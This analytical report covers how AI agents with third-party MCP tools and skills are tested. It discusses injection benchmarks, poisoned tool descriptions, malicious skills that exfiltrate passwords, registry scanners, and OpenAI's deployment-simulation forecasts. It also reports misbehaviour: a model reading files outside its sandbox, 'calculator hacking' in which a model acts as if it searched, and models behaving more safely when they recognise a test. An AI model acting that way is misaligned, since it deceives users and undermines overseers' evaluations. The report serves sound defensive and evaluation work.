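OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score too close to perfect for the results to be useful. Judging by their names, these were the tests closest to the office manager's situation. Dropping them is reasonable, but a near-perfect score against old attacks doesn't show that connectors are safe. On Anthropic's coding scenarios, attacks succeeded about six times as often when the only change was a better attacker.

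### Harmful requests in the system cards

Both companies also test cases where the harmful request comes from the user. Anthropic gave the model the standard Claude Code tools and 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and ran each request ten times. The model refused in 90.3% of runs. It still helped with 98.4% of legitimate security tasks.

The refusal rate in Anthropic's section on agent safety applies only to the base agent. The section doesn't include a second run with skills installed, although ordinary, well-meant skills made small models more likely to carry out harmful requests. The rate could be the same with such skills, but a firm that installs 20 coding skills has no published figure to rely on.

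OpenAI comes closer with a test called "Chat Plugins", in which the model can act through plugin services connected to a conversation. The company found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at recognizing harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions. But OpenAI refers to the plugins as its own services and doesn't describe any as malicious.

Broader alignment tests have a similar limit. Anthropic ran most of its tests for problems such as deception on the model itself, with various harnesses and system prompts, rather than on products such as Claude Code. A few days after publishing its alignment results, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

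### Why a score for tool output may not cover descriptions and skills

A model can be good at ignoring instructions in tool output and still follow those in a poisoned tool description, as GPT-5 did in MCP Security Bench. In ClawSafety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar gap between instructions in web pages and instructions in skills.

A likely reason is where the text appears. Developers can train a model to distrust tool output because it has a marked place in the conversation. The same training wouldn't work for tool descriptions and skills, because the model has to rely on them to do its job.

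The safeguards may not carry over either. A probe that inspects tool results doesn't cover tool descriptions. It might inspect a skill if the model opens the file through a tool, but finding instructions there isn't a useful warning, since skills normally contain instructions. A filter on tool calls is more promising because it can stop the payroll email regardless of what text prompted it, but it would have to detect that the manager didn't want the email sent.

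If attacks arrive through several channels, the overall rate depends on all of them:

Overall attack success rate = sum over channels of (share of attacks using the channel × success rate in that channel)

Suppose a model obeys 0.1% of attacks in tool output and 40% of attacks in tool descriptions, and only one attack in 100 uses a description. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 0.5%, which is five times the rate for tool output.

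None of this shows that the newest models are weak against poisoned descriptions. Training against one kind of injection may help with others, which would fit the low failure rates of recent Anthropic models in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. But that study used fixed texts, and Fable 5.1's coding scores show that a model can rarely fail against fixed attacks yet fail much more often against an attacker that adapts. To find out whether the newest models are weak here, an evaluator would need to test them against an adaptive attacker that uses descriptions and skills.

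### Screening skills without the agent

Registries use scanners that examine a skill's files and decide whether to flag them. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub, for example, combines a scan based on VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, with its own system.

Scanners work in three main ways. Some check a skill's files against a list of known warning signs, which is fast and easy to audit but misses anything not on the list. Others use a language model to read the skill and judge its intent. This can catch a wider range of problems, but the skill's text can mislead the model. A few run the code in a sandbox, which reveals only the behavior that occurs during the test. Only one of the six public scanners that Wang and colleagues compared ran skills.

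Their own system, MalSkills, traces data through a whole skill. It first lists sensitive operations in the skill's code, settings and written instructions, such as reading a file or sending something over the internet. It then links operations that handle the same data into chains. If the reminder skill reads a file of passwords in one place and uploads a "diagnostic report" in another, the system checks whether the passwords end up in the report. Finally, it compares these chains with known malicious patterns and uses a language model to assess unfamiliar ones.

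On a test set of 200 real skills, the MalSkills scanner had an F1 score of 0.93. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious skills that are flagged). Five existing scanners scored between 5 and 87 percentage points lower. MalSkills' score varied from 0.76 to 0.93 depending on the language model it used, so a registry that switches to a cheaper model may get noticeably worse results from the same scanner.

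Wang and colleagues then scanned 150,108 skills from seven public registries. MalSkills flagged 620, and the researchers manually confirmed that 400 of those were malicious. They reported all 400 to the platforms and maintainers, who had not yet confirmed them when the paper appeared.

The scanner's test scores were a poor guide to its performance on this larger collection. On the test set, it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills. At that rate it would have flagged about 7,500 harmless skills in the registries, but only 220 of the flagged skills went unconfirmed, or about 0.15% of the collection. The harmless skills in the test set were probably harder to judge than the average skill in a registry. The scanner's recall could also differ in the registries, perhaps for the worse. The paper reports no manual review of the 149,488 skills that MalSkills didn't flag, so 400 is a minimum for the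 number of malicious skills.

Even a scanner with no errors would check less than the office manager needs to know. It can't detect whether the manager agreed to send client names to a delivery service, because the files it scans don't record that agreement. It may also pass skills that are dangerous only in combination. And it should pass a legitimate invoicing guide, even if the guide makes an agent more willing to help with fraud.

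Screening can also overstate the danger. A skill may contain a malicious line that the manager's agent would notice and refuse to follow. The registry should still remove the skill, since other people's agents may be less careful. But the number of malicious skills in a registry doesn't measure how often agents do harm.

### Why approval expires

A scan covers only the version scanned. A skill's author can release an update the next day, so a copy of a popular skill could be harmless when it enters a registry and gain a malicious script after people install it. A skill may also download part of its code when it runs, and the scan might never cover that part.

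A harness can easily detect some changes by comparing a skill's files, or a tool's description, with a stored copy of the approved version and flagging any difference for a new review. This comparison misses changes to code on the bookkeeping company's machines, which can change while the description stays the same.

Approval of a whole configuration goes out of date faster than approval of any one part. Suppose the manager's assistant has ten tools and skills, and each changes independently about once every 90 days. The chance that all ten are unchanged after 30 days is e^(−10 × 30/90), or about 4%. Someone has to review the changes to find out which ones matter, even though most will be bug fixes.

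The model behind an agent also changes. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on September 1 and released Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. A skill that the older model handled safely might mislead the newer one, or the reverse. The model can even change during a session through automatic fallback, so a firm that approved its skills with Fable 5.1 may end up using them with Opus 4.8.

### Who is placed to test what

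The registry is the only party that can stop a bad skill before anyone installs it. It can scan every upload and new version, and removing a bad skill protects all of the registry's users. This is a strong reason to require it to rescan after each change and publish its scanner's error rates. The registry can't reasonably certify that a skill is safe for a particular firm, because it doesn't know the firm's agent or permissions. Requirements on registries also don't cover skills that people copy directly from a project's files.

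A harness maker controls how third-party text reaches the model and which actions the model can take, so it could test whether poisoned text in a skill or in a tool's description or output leads to a harmful tool call. But the vendors that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports don't seem to consider this their job.

The model's developer is best placed to test its judgment, since only the developer can retrain the model, and an improvement reaches every harness that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI also make harnesses, so they could test both together before release. They can't know what people will install, so they can't be expected to predict the manager's exact risk, but they could report results with and without some third-party tools and skills installed. OpenAI already evaluates models on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, so tests that resemble real work are feasible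 at scale.

Developers also have an interest in good scores. A government institute doesn't share that interest and can run the same attacks on competing models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan and model developers on the benchmark of fixed attacks. Outside testing has also found problems that internal testing missed. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own alignment tests, found its recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox.

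Institutes depend on developers for access. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking filters on, so much of an outside coding test may measure the older fallback model. With ten weeks between releases, a slow evaluation may also be out of date by the time it is published. Institutes are probably better suited to checking developers' methods and a common set of cases than to approving every release.

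Only the organization that deploys the agent knows the full configuration, what data the agent can reach and what its staff meant to authorize. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends testing connectors, uploads and browsing tools as well as the model, checking every tool call against the user's permissions, and requiring human approval for payments and data exports. A company like Block, which has an internal skills marketplace, could do most of this. The office manager could insist on approving payments, and perhaps try the reminder skill on made-up clients first, but can't run thousands of attacks against someone else's bookkeeping server.

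## Which tools agents have in practice

The tools that people publish, download, install together and call are four different populations, and a figure for one can be badly wrong for another. For example, a bookkeeping company might publish a server with a dozen tools, and thousands of firms might download it. An office manager's assistant at one of those firms might have the server installed alongside one skill and three built-in tools, but call only the invoice search in a normal week.

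Poisoned tool descriptions can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool, so the risk depends on which tools each agent has installed. The risk from malicious scripts depends on which scripts agents run.

| Population | Public data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Censuses of MCP servers and scans of skill registries | Private tools |
| Downloaded | Monthly totals from two package sites, and registries' own counters | Remote servers, which users don't download |
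| Installed together on one agent | Almost none | Which tools and skills share a context |
| Called | Totals from a few server operators and one registry | What else the agent had installed at the time |

### The UK AI Security Institute's census

The most detailed public count comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026.

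Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from a registry called Smithery, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read each project's README (its introductory page), discard projects that weren't servers, and list the tools of the rest. The census therefore relies on what developers wrote for human readers, which may differ from the descriptions their servers send to a model.

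The same model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The model also assigned each tool to one of 12 broad kinds of work, based on the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Fourteen people with graduate training in machine learning labeled samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time on what a tool does and 74% on the kind of work.

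| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
| Scientific research and analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |

The first three rows classify tools by kind of work and the last three by what the tools do, so each tool can appear in both groups. The office manager's invoice search belongs to a category that is fairly common among published tools but makes up a small share of downloads.

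Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives a starting share of 24% instead of the paper's 27%. The summary may rely on an earlier version of the data, since several of its other trends end in January 2026. Either starting share is based on relatively few downloads. There were about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. Action tools also made up 65% of downloads over the whole period, which suggests that their share had leveled off by the time most of the downloads took place.

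### What download counts leave out

Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers, about one in five, to download records. Programmers install these servers from NPM or PyPI, two sites that distribute software packages. A programmer may add a download each time they set up a coding agent on a new virtual machine. The records omit installs from saved copies or private mirrors, ready-made connectors that office workers turn on in Claude, and servers that run on somebody else's machines, such as the office manager's bookkeeping server.

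Package downloads overrepresent programmers. Smithery's counters include remote servers, and Stein reports that software and IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery in early to mid-2025, compared with 90% of package downloads. The paper's appendix gives lower Smithery figures, 65% and 75%, so the bias may be larger than the main text suggests.

The method also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools for searching files and one for deleting them, each download adds nine uses to the perception count and one to the action count, even if agents mostly use the server to delete files.

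Downloads are concentrated in a few servers. The top 13 servers on NPM received 79% of server downloads there, and the top 13 on PyPI received 43%. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could therefore affect the results. Official servers from registered companies account for 5% of the tools but 58% of the downloads. A tool picked at random from the census is therefore likely to have few users.

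*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) covers 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, which the AI company Cohere collected from seven directories in May 2026. That is about four times Stein's count from three months earlier, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Cohere searched more directories and Stein excluded projects without a star. Cohere found that only 2.6% of the tools could complete a recorded occupational task on their own. Many of the others handle one step, as the invoice search does, so an agent would need several of them to do the whole job.

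### From downloads to installed sets and calls

Download counts are also a poor guide to how often skills are installed. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) covers 26,502 skills collected from ClawHub up to March 18, 2026. Most had between 30 and 60 downloads, and fewer than 10% had more than 1,000. But ClawHub's count of installations had only recently passed 150,000, or about six per skill. Many downloads apparently don't lead to an installation that ClawHub can count. Some may come from automated programs, including researchers' crawlers.

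The available data show which tools come on the same server, but not which servers users combine. A server in Stein's census has about nine tools on average, and a user who connects it normally gets all of them. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* asks whether tools from different developers will work together or hinder one another. Answering that for ordinary users would require data on the combinations they have.

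Server operators can count the calls their servers receive. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, reports more than five million tool calls every working day through its MCP server, from over a million monthly users. These figures show heavy use of one company's tools, but not how often the agents also had a skill from an unknown author installed.

Calls to skills are harder to count from outside, because the registry needn't receive any signal when a model opens an installed skill.

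### How many published skills are bad

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious or suspicious range from 0.16% to well over 30%, and one registry's verdicts on a single day can span most of that range. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) recorded ClawHub's automated verdicts on 67,453 skills on May 31, 2026. The registry rated 206 malicious (0.3%) and another 25,504 suspicious (38%).

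| Study | Where and when | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Malicious behavior that appeared in a sandbox and that two researchers confirmed | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Wang and colleagues, *MALSKILLS* | Seven registries, early 2026 | Skills that a scanner flagged and researchers confirmed as malicious | 400 of 150,108 (0.27%) |
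| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May 2026 | Automated "malicious" verdicts | 206 of 67,453 (0.31%) |
| Snyk technical report | ClawHub, up to February 3, 2026 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand, from a partial review | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| Snyk technical report | Same skills | At least one critical issue, according to a scanner | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Skills.rest and SkillsMP | At least one vulnerability, according to a scanner | 26.1% of 31,132 |
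| Hu and colleagues | ClawHub, up to March 18, 2026 | "Suspicious" or "malicious" labels on the platform | Over 30% of 26,502 |

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) is a report from Snyk, a company that sells security software.

Much of the range comes from what each study counts as bad. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used the same two registries as Liu and colleagues but reported a rate about 160 times higher. It counted vulnerabilities, which include honest mistakes such as a reminder skill handling a password carelessly, while Liu and colleagues required signs of deliberate abuse. Hu and colleagues found that many of the developers with the most flagged skills were companies or organizations with no malicious intent, whose skills did inherently risky things such as automation. The earlier finding that 4.93%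 of skills serve prohibited or restricted uses relies on another definition, under which a skill can count as harmful even if it does what it advertises.

### What confirmation adds and misses

Liu and colleagues' results show how much the rate depends on how thoroughly a study checks the skills it flags. Their initial scan, which used fixed patterns and a language model, flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4% of the collection. They ran these in a sandbox with fake passwords, and 762 (0.8% of the collection) did something suspicious. After two researchers independently reviewed the logs and code, 157 remained. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and software for security testing.

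The final figure is a minimum because the sandbox missed attacks that needed more than one session. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that about 1.9% were such attacks. If that share held for all 4,130, there would be about 78 more malicious skills, raising the rate to 0.24%.

Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that did not activate during the 60-second test. If all of these were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%. The sandbox results don't show how many were, because code that never ran could be an attack, an unfinished feature or something harmless. The true rate could therefore be much higher than even the most carefully confirmed figure.

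Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review everything Snyk's scanner flagged, so their 76 confirmed cases (1.9% of the skills scanned) are also a minimum. Koi Research counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%, in an audit that Koc and colleagues cite. Koi's rate is much closer to the 13.4% of skills in Snyk's scan that had a critical issue than to the 1.9% that were confirmed.

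Summaries can easily lose these distinctions. A Snyk blog post (2026) announced "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. Snyk's technical report gives 1,467 as the number of skills with any kind of security issue, which is 36.8% of those scanned. It puts the prompt injection rate on ClawHub at 2.6%. In their MalSkills paper, Wang and colleagues then repeated the 1,467 figure as a count of malicious payloads.

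### The registry, the detector and the copies

Rates differ between registries even when the detector is the same. Based on Wang and colleagues' counts, the confirmed share is about 0.61% on ClawHub and 0.02% on skills.sh, a more than 25-fold difference. These percentages are approximate because the registry totals include some duplicates.

The date of a count also affects its results. ClawHub hosted fewer than 4,000 skills in early February 2026 and listed more than 67,000 at the end of May. One attacker's 40 skills would make up about 1% of the first collection and about 0.06% of the second. Koc and colleagues also counted only skills that were public on the day of their count, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

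The measured rate of malicious skills on a single registry can depend on the detector. On Skills.rest, Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 malicious skills out of 25,187 (0.08%), while Wang and colleagues confirmed 58 out of 9,643 (0.60%). The two teams collected different sets of skills, so the detectors may not explain the whole gap. But on Wang and colleagues' test set of 100 malicious skills, existing scanners each caught between 4 and 93.

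Scanners also look for different things. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners that ClawHub uses and found that all three flagged only 0.69% of skills, while just one scanner flagged 81.9% of the skills that were flagged at all. The malware checker VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks at instructions and permissions, flagged only 7% of those but 75% of the skills rated suspicious. The share of a registry's skills that are flagged could therefore rise sharply if the registry added a scanner, even without new uploads.

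Re-running a detector doesn't always reproduce its results. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of the 157 malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' study, because many of the repositories had disappeared. When they ran that study's public scanner on the 57, it detected six.

Copies also make these counts harder to interpret. One attacker produced 54.1% of Liu and colleagues' 157 cases, and without that attacker the rate would fall to about 0.07%. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive for their test set, but only 100 were unique. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted a skill again if its author republished it under a new name. This makes sense for a registry that has to remove every copy, but it exaggerates the variety of attacks.

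### Which figure answers which question

The confirmed counts are the best evidence of how many attacks researchers have found on public registries, but they exclude undiscovered ones. The broader figures, from 26% to 38%, are more useful for estimating how many skills a cautious reviewer would have to examine, though most of those skills may be harmless in ordinary use.

These figures don't measure the chance that a skill the manager installs is malicious. Snyk wrote in a blog post that a skill its readers had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but that would follow only if people picked skills from ClawHub at random.

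People may tend to choose safer skills. Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, whereas 100 random skills from ClawHub would have about 13. This is weaker evidence that popular skills contain less confirmed malware, because at ClawHub's rate of 1.9%, 100 random skills would include none about 15% of the time.

Popularity isn't a reliable sign that a skill is safe, since attackers can inflate download counts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills reach significant download counts before ClawHub removed them.

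Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, and harmless skills average 50 installations each. If malicious skills average 5, they make up 0.1% of all installations. If attackers promote their skills well enough to average 200, the share is 3.9%. The registry has the same proportion of malicious skills in both cases, but an installed skill is almost 40 times as likely to be malicious in the second.

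A sample of suspicious files would be even less representative. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analyzes 35,878 submitted skills. People may submit a skill because something about it worries them, so the malicious share of such a collection would be a poor estimate of the share in a whole registry.

### Skill quality and language

Badly written skills are far more common than confirmed malicious ones. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 31 automated checks on 138,133 SKILL.md files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. Many defects are minor, such as a heading that repeats the skill's name. The most common defect, found in 52.3% of skills, is a summary with no guidance on when to use the skill.

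An agent may never open an installed skill if its summary is weak. In a test on 20,000 skills, a simple word-matching search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its summary passed the checks and 82.6% of the time when it didn't. Agents usually choose skills with a language model, so the effect in practice could be larger or smaller. In a safety test, a published skill with a dangerous script may therefore be less likely to run if its summary is weak.

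Quality also varies by source. Only 3.1% of skills for OpenClaw, the harness that ClawHub serves, had no detected defects, compared with 13.5% of those for Cursor. At least 14.4% of all skills showed signs that an AI system had helped write them, and these had more safety and portability problems than the rest. One repository supplied 17,284 skills, about an eighth of the collection, so it strongly affects any overall average.

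Skills also differ by language. Hu and colleagues compared 17,499 English skills on ClawHub with 3,882 Chinese ones. The English skills were more often technical building blocks, for tasks such as connecting to other software, automating a browser or managing an agent's memory. The Chinese skills more often served a specific purpose, such as making videos, running social media accounts or handling finance. The researchers didn't compare risk by language, so the Chinese skills could be safer or more dangerous. But because the skills differ in purpose, results from OpenSkillRisk, which used only English skills, may not apply to users who mostly install Chinese ones.

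### Private tools and unseen combinations

Companies' own tools are mostly missing from these data. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that companies use internal MCP servers more than public ones. Cohere suspects that the missing tools are weighted toward back-office work, which would include the office manager's invoices. Liu and colleagues excluded private repositories, skills that people share directly, company deployments and official collections. Internal tools might be safer because colleagues review them, or riskier because they have access to sensitive records, but public counts can't show which.

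More tools may also go uncounted as agents begin to write their own. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Those servers were public, but a census would miss any tool that an agent writes for one task and then deletes.

The studies of malicious skills also don't measure how common poisoned MCP tools are. Stein and Cohere sorted tools by what they do and didn't check their descriptions for malicious instructions, so neither census can show how often users encounter poisoned descriptions.

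Download totals, even accurate ones, don't show which skills are installed together. Suppose 1,000 people download a skill that reads files and 1,000 download a skill that sends data over the internet. There could be 1,000 agents with both skills or 2,000 agents with one each, and only in the first case could the two skills together leak a file.

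## How evaluators can sample realistic sets of tools

A registry with only 100 tools allows 75,287,520 different sets of five. Testing each set once, at a minute per test, would take 143 years.

Evaluators can estimate an average across all sets by testing a random sample of them. The estimate's precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of sets, just as a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. If an agent acts unsafely with 10% of sets, the estimate from a random sample of 1,000 will usually fall between 8% and 12%.

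Deciding which sets to sample from is harder. Giving all 75 million an equal chance would produce many sets that nobody has installed, such as one with five rival calendar tools. Evaluators have four main ways to choose tools, each suited to a different question.

| How the evaluator chooses tools | Question the test answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, to fit a situation | Can the agent cope with this situation? | How often the situation arises |
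| By searching for risky ones | How often does the agent act unsafely once it has a risky skill? | How many agents have one |
| By how much people use them | How does the agent behave with common tools? | Rare tools, and which tools people combine |
| By replaying real sessions | How would a new model handle the work people recently gave an old one? | New tools and very rare failures |

### Choosing tools by hand

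LPS-Bench (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which supplied some of the harmful requests in the tests of harmless skills, has 570 cases built from 65 scenarios. For each case, one language model wrote the user's request, another wrote simulated tools to suit it, and a third wrote the criteria for passing. People then reviewed each case. The benchmark uses simulated tools to avoid real damage and because many realistic services have no public interface for an agent to use.

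In one case, a user wants theater tickets for "the product leads" and tells the agent to use the office login and "the card we used last time". The agent finds several saved cards and no list of names, so it should ask before booking anything.

This approach lets researchers control every tool and test a danger that is rare in practice. But the reviewers also rejected cases that seemed too simple, so the failure rate partly reflects how difficult they wanted the benchmark to be and doesn't measure how often the office manager's assistant would book the wrong tickets.

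### OpenSkillRisk's path from 224,270 skills to 263

OpenSkillRisk began with skills that people had published, but Liu and colleagues deliberately searched for risky ones.

| Stage | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Collected from two marketplaces | 224,270 |
| After removing very short files, duplicates and skills not in English | 175,891 |
| After a rule-based scan and a first review by a language model | 4,308 |
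| After a second review by a stronger model | 1,799 |
| After sampling, a third model review and human checks | 263 |

The second review divided the candidates into 161 malicious skills and 1,618 context-dependent ones. (These add up to 1,779, and the paper doesn't explain the other 20.) Liu and colleagues kept all the malicious candidates for the next stage because they were scarce. They sampled about a quarter of the context-dependent ones, making sure each type of attack was represented. After the final checks, 139 malicious and 124 context-dependent skills remained. The benchmark therefore includes 86% of the malicious candidates but only 8% of the context-dependent ones.

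An evaluator who knows these chances can partly undo their effect by giving more weight to the context-dependent skills, as in the earlier estimate of 34% for GPT-5.4. This correction is uncertain because the final checks rejected about two-thirds of the sampled context-dependent skills, but only 14% of the malicious ones. If every rejected skill was a false alarm, there were fewer context-dependent candidates than it seemed, and GPT-5.4's weighted rate would be about 30%.

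Weighting cannot account for the 174,092 skills that never became candidates. Most are presumably harmless, but even harmless skills can change how an agent responds to harmful requests.

### Weighting tools by use

In a sample weighted by use, a tool with 1,000 installations is ten times as likely to be selected as one with 100. Snyk came close to this in its technical report by scanning the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but it examined files and didn't test how agents behaved with the skills.

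Weighting tools by use makes each one realistic, but the combination may still be unrealistic. The office manager has a bookkeeping server and a reminder skill because both help with unpaid invoices. An evaluator who drew five popular tools independently might get three ways to control a browser and two programming aids. To avoid this, evaluators need to know which tools people install together, and there is almost no public data on that.

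### Replaying real deployments

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids building sets of tools altogether by starting with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
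2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Use an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grading model, then count how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the new model, apply the same grading to real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as inventing a tool's results or producing hateful content. They left out business accounts, the Codex agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the sample probably didn't include work like the office manager's.

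### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The paper's individual results for GPT-5.4 also have a median error of about 1.5 times.

But a forecast that simply assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 also had a median error of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues found no evidence that simulation was more accurate overall than this simpler forecast (p = 0.66). Simulation did better when behavior had changed, coming closer to the truth for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5.

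Simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. These figures cover only disallowed content, such as hate or harassment, and changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including smaller changes, simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses on the larger changes were ties, because the prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they couldn't predict whether it would increase.

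The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of using older conversations, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that better engineering could prevent many of the biggest errors, though the team had not yet shown this with a new set of forecasts.

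The timing was also less strict than for an ordinary advance prediction. The team registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts after the release. Nobody on the team had looked at the real results before filing the new ones.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no examples about 37% of the time. Finding a new kind of misbehavior is harder than counting a known one. In the GPT-5.4 study, which had about 700,000 conversations, the researchers set the threshold for finding new kinds at roughly 1 in 35,000 because they assumed the audit might need ten examples to detect a pattern.

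### Simulating the tools

Replaying agent sessions could reproduce real tool configurations, including combinations that no evaluator would think to test. But Williams and colleagues don't break down their results by installed tool or skill, so their study can't show how well the method forecasts behavior with third-party tools or skills.

Agents are also harder to replay than chats. The new model may request a tool call that the old one never made, so there is no recorded result to give it. Running the call on a live system could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaking a file. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool's result. They gave this simulator four aids:

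- the original session, so that an identical call could get the same result
- a copy of the code repository as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run many commands for real
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a GPT-5.4 discriminator pairs of runs that began identically, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The discriminator chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

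This shows that the results looked plausible to GPT-5.4, the same model that wrote them. A stronger model might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed. Even plausible results could make the agent misbehave more or less often than real ones would. To check this, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones.

The setting was unusually favorable because OpenAI had the code its employees were working on. A developer replaying the office manager's session wouldn't have the bookkeeping company's database as it stood in October. The simulator could invent four unpaid invoices in the right format, but it might leave out the odd client note that would have misled the agent.

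*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test agent at the digital bank Nubank that read the live definitions of MCP tools, while a simulator invented correctly formatted results for tools that depended on stored data. The bank could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, but most of the engineering work went into connecting the parts, and the simulated tools needed continual adjustment to match the real systems. Live definitions are useful to an evaluator worried about tool poisoning because a malicious change to a description would reach the test agent, but an instruction hidden in a real customer record would not, since the simulator makes up the records.

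### Whether the model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness can make an agent look safer than it is. For example, an agent might be more careful with a suspicious skill if the home folder around it looked fake.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any discussion of how its work was being overseen.

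| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognize largely because of their format, such as exam-style questions. Replay avoids most of these clues because a real person wrote the request. Some real conversations look like tests too, for example when a user tries out the model or asks for help with schoolwork.

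These results come from ChatGPT conversations, not from agents with simulated tools. An agent has more chances to notice something wrong because it can inspect files and compare results from different tools. The first measure also shows only that the model can recognize a test when asked, not that it notices one unprompted.

OpenAI used deployment simulation again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as another OpenAI model, Sol, in simulated internal Codex tasks. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* contrasts such modest gains with a staged hacking test in which the rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to 0% for Astra. The post attributes part of the difference to Astra recognizing that the test was staged. That may be right, but the test imitated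 an earlier security incident, so OpenAI may also have worked hardest on that kind of behavior. Either way, the staged result is a poor guide to how much Astra improved in ordinary work.

### What outsiders can replay

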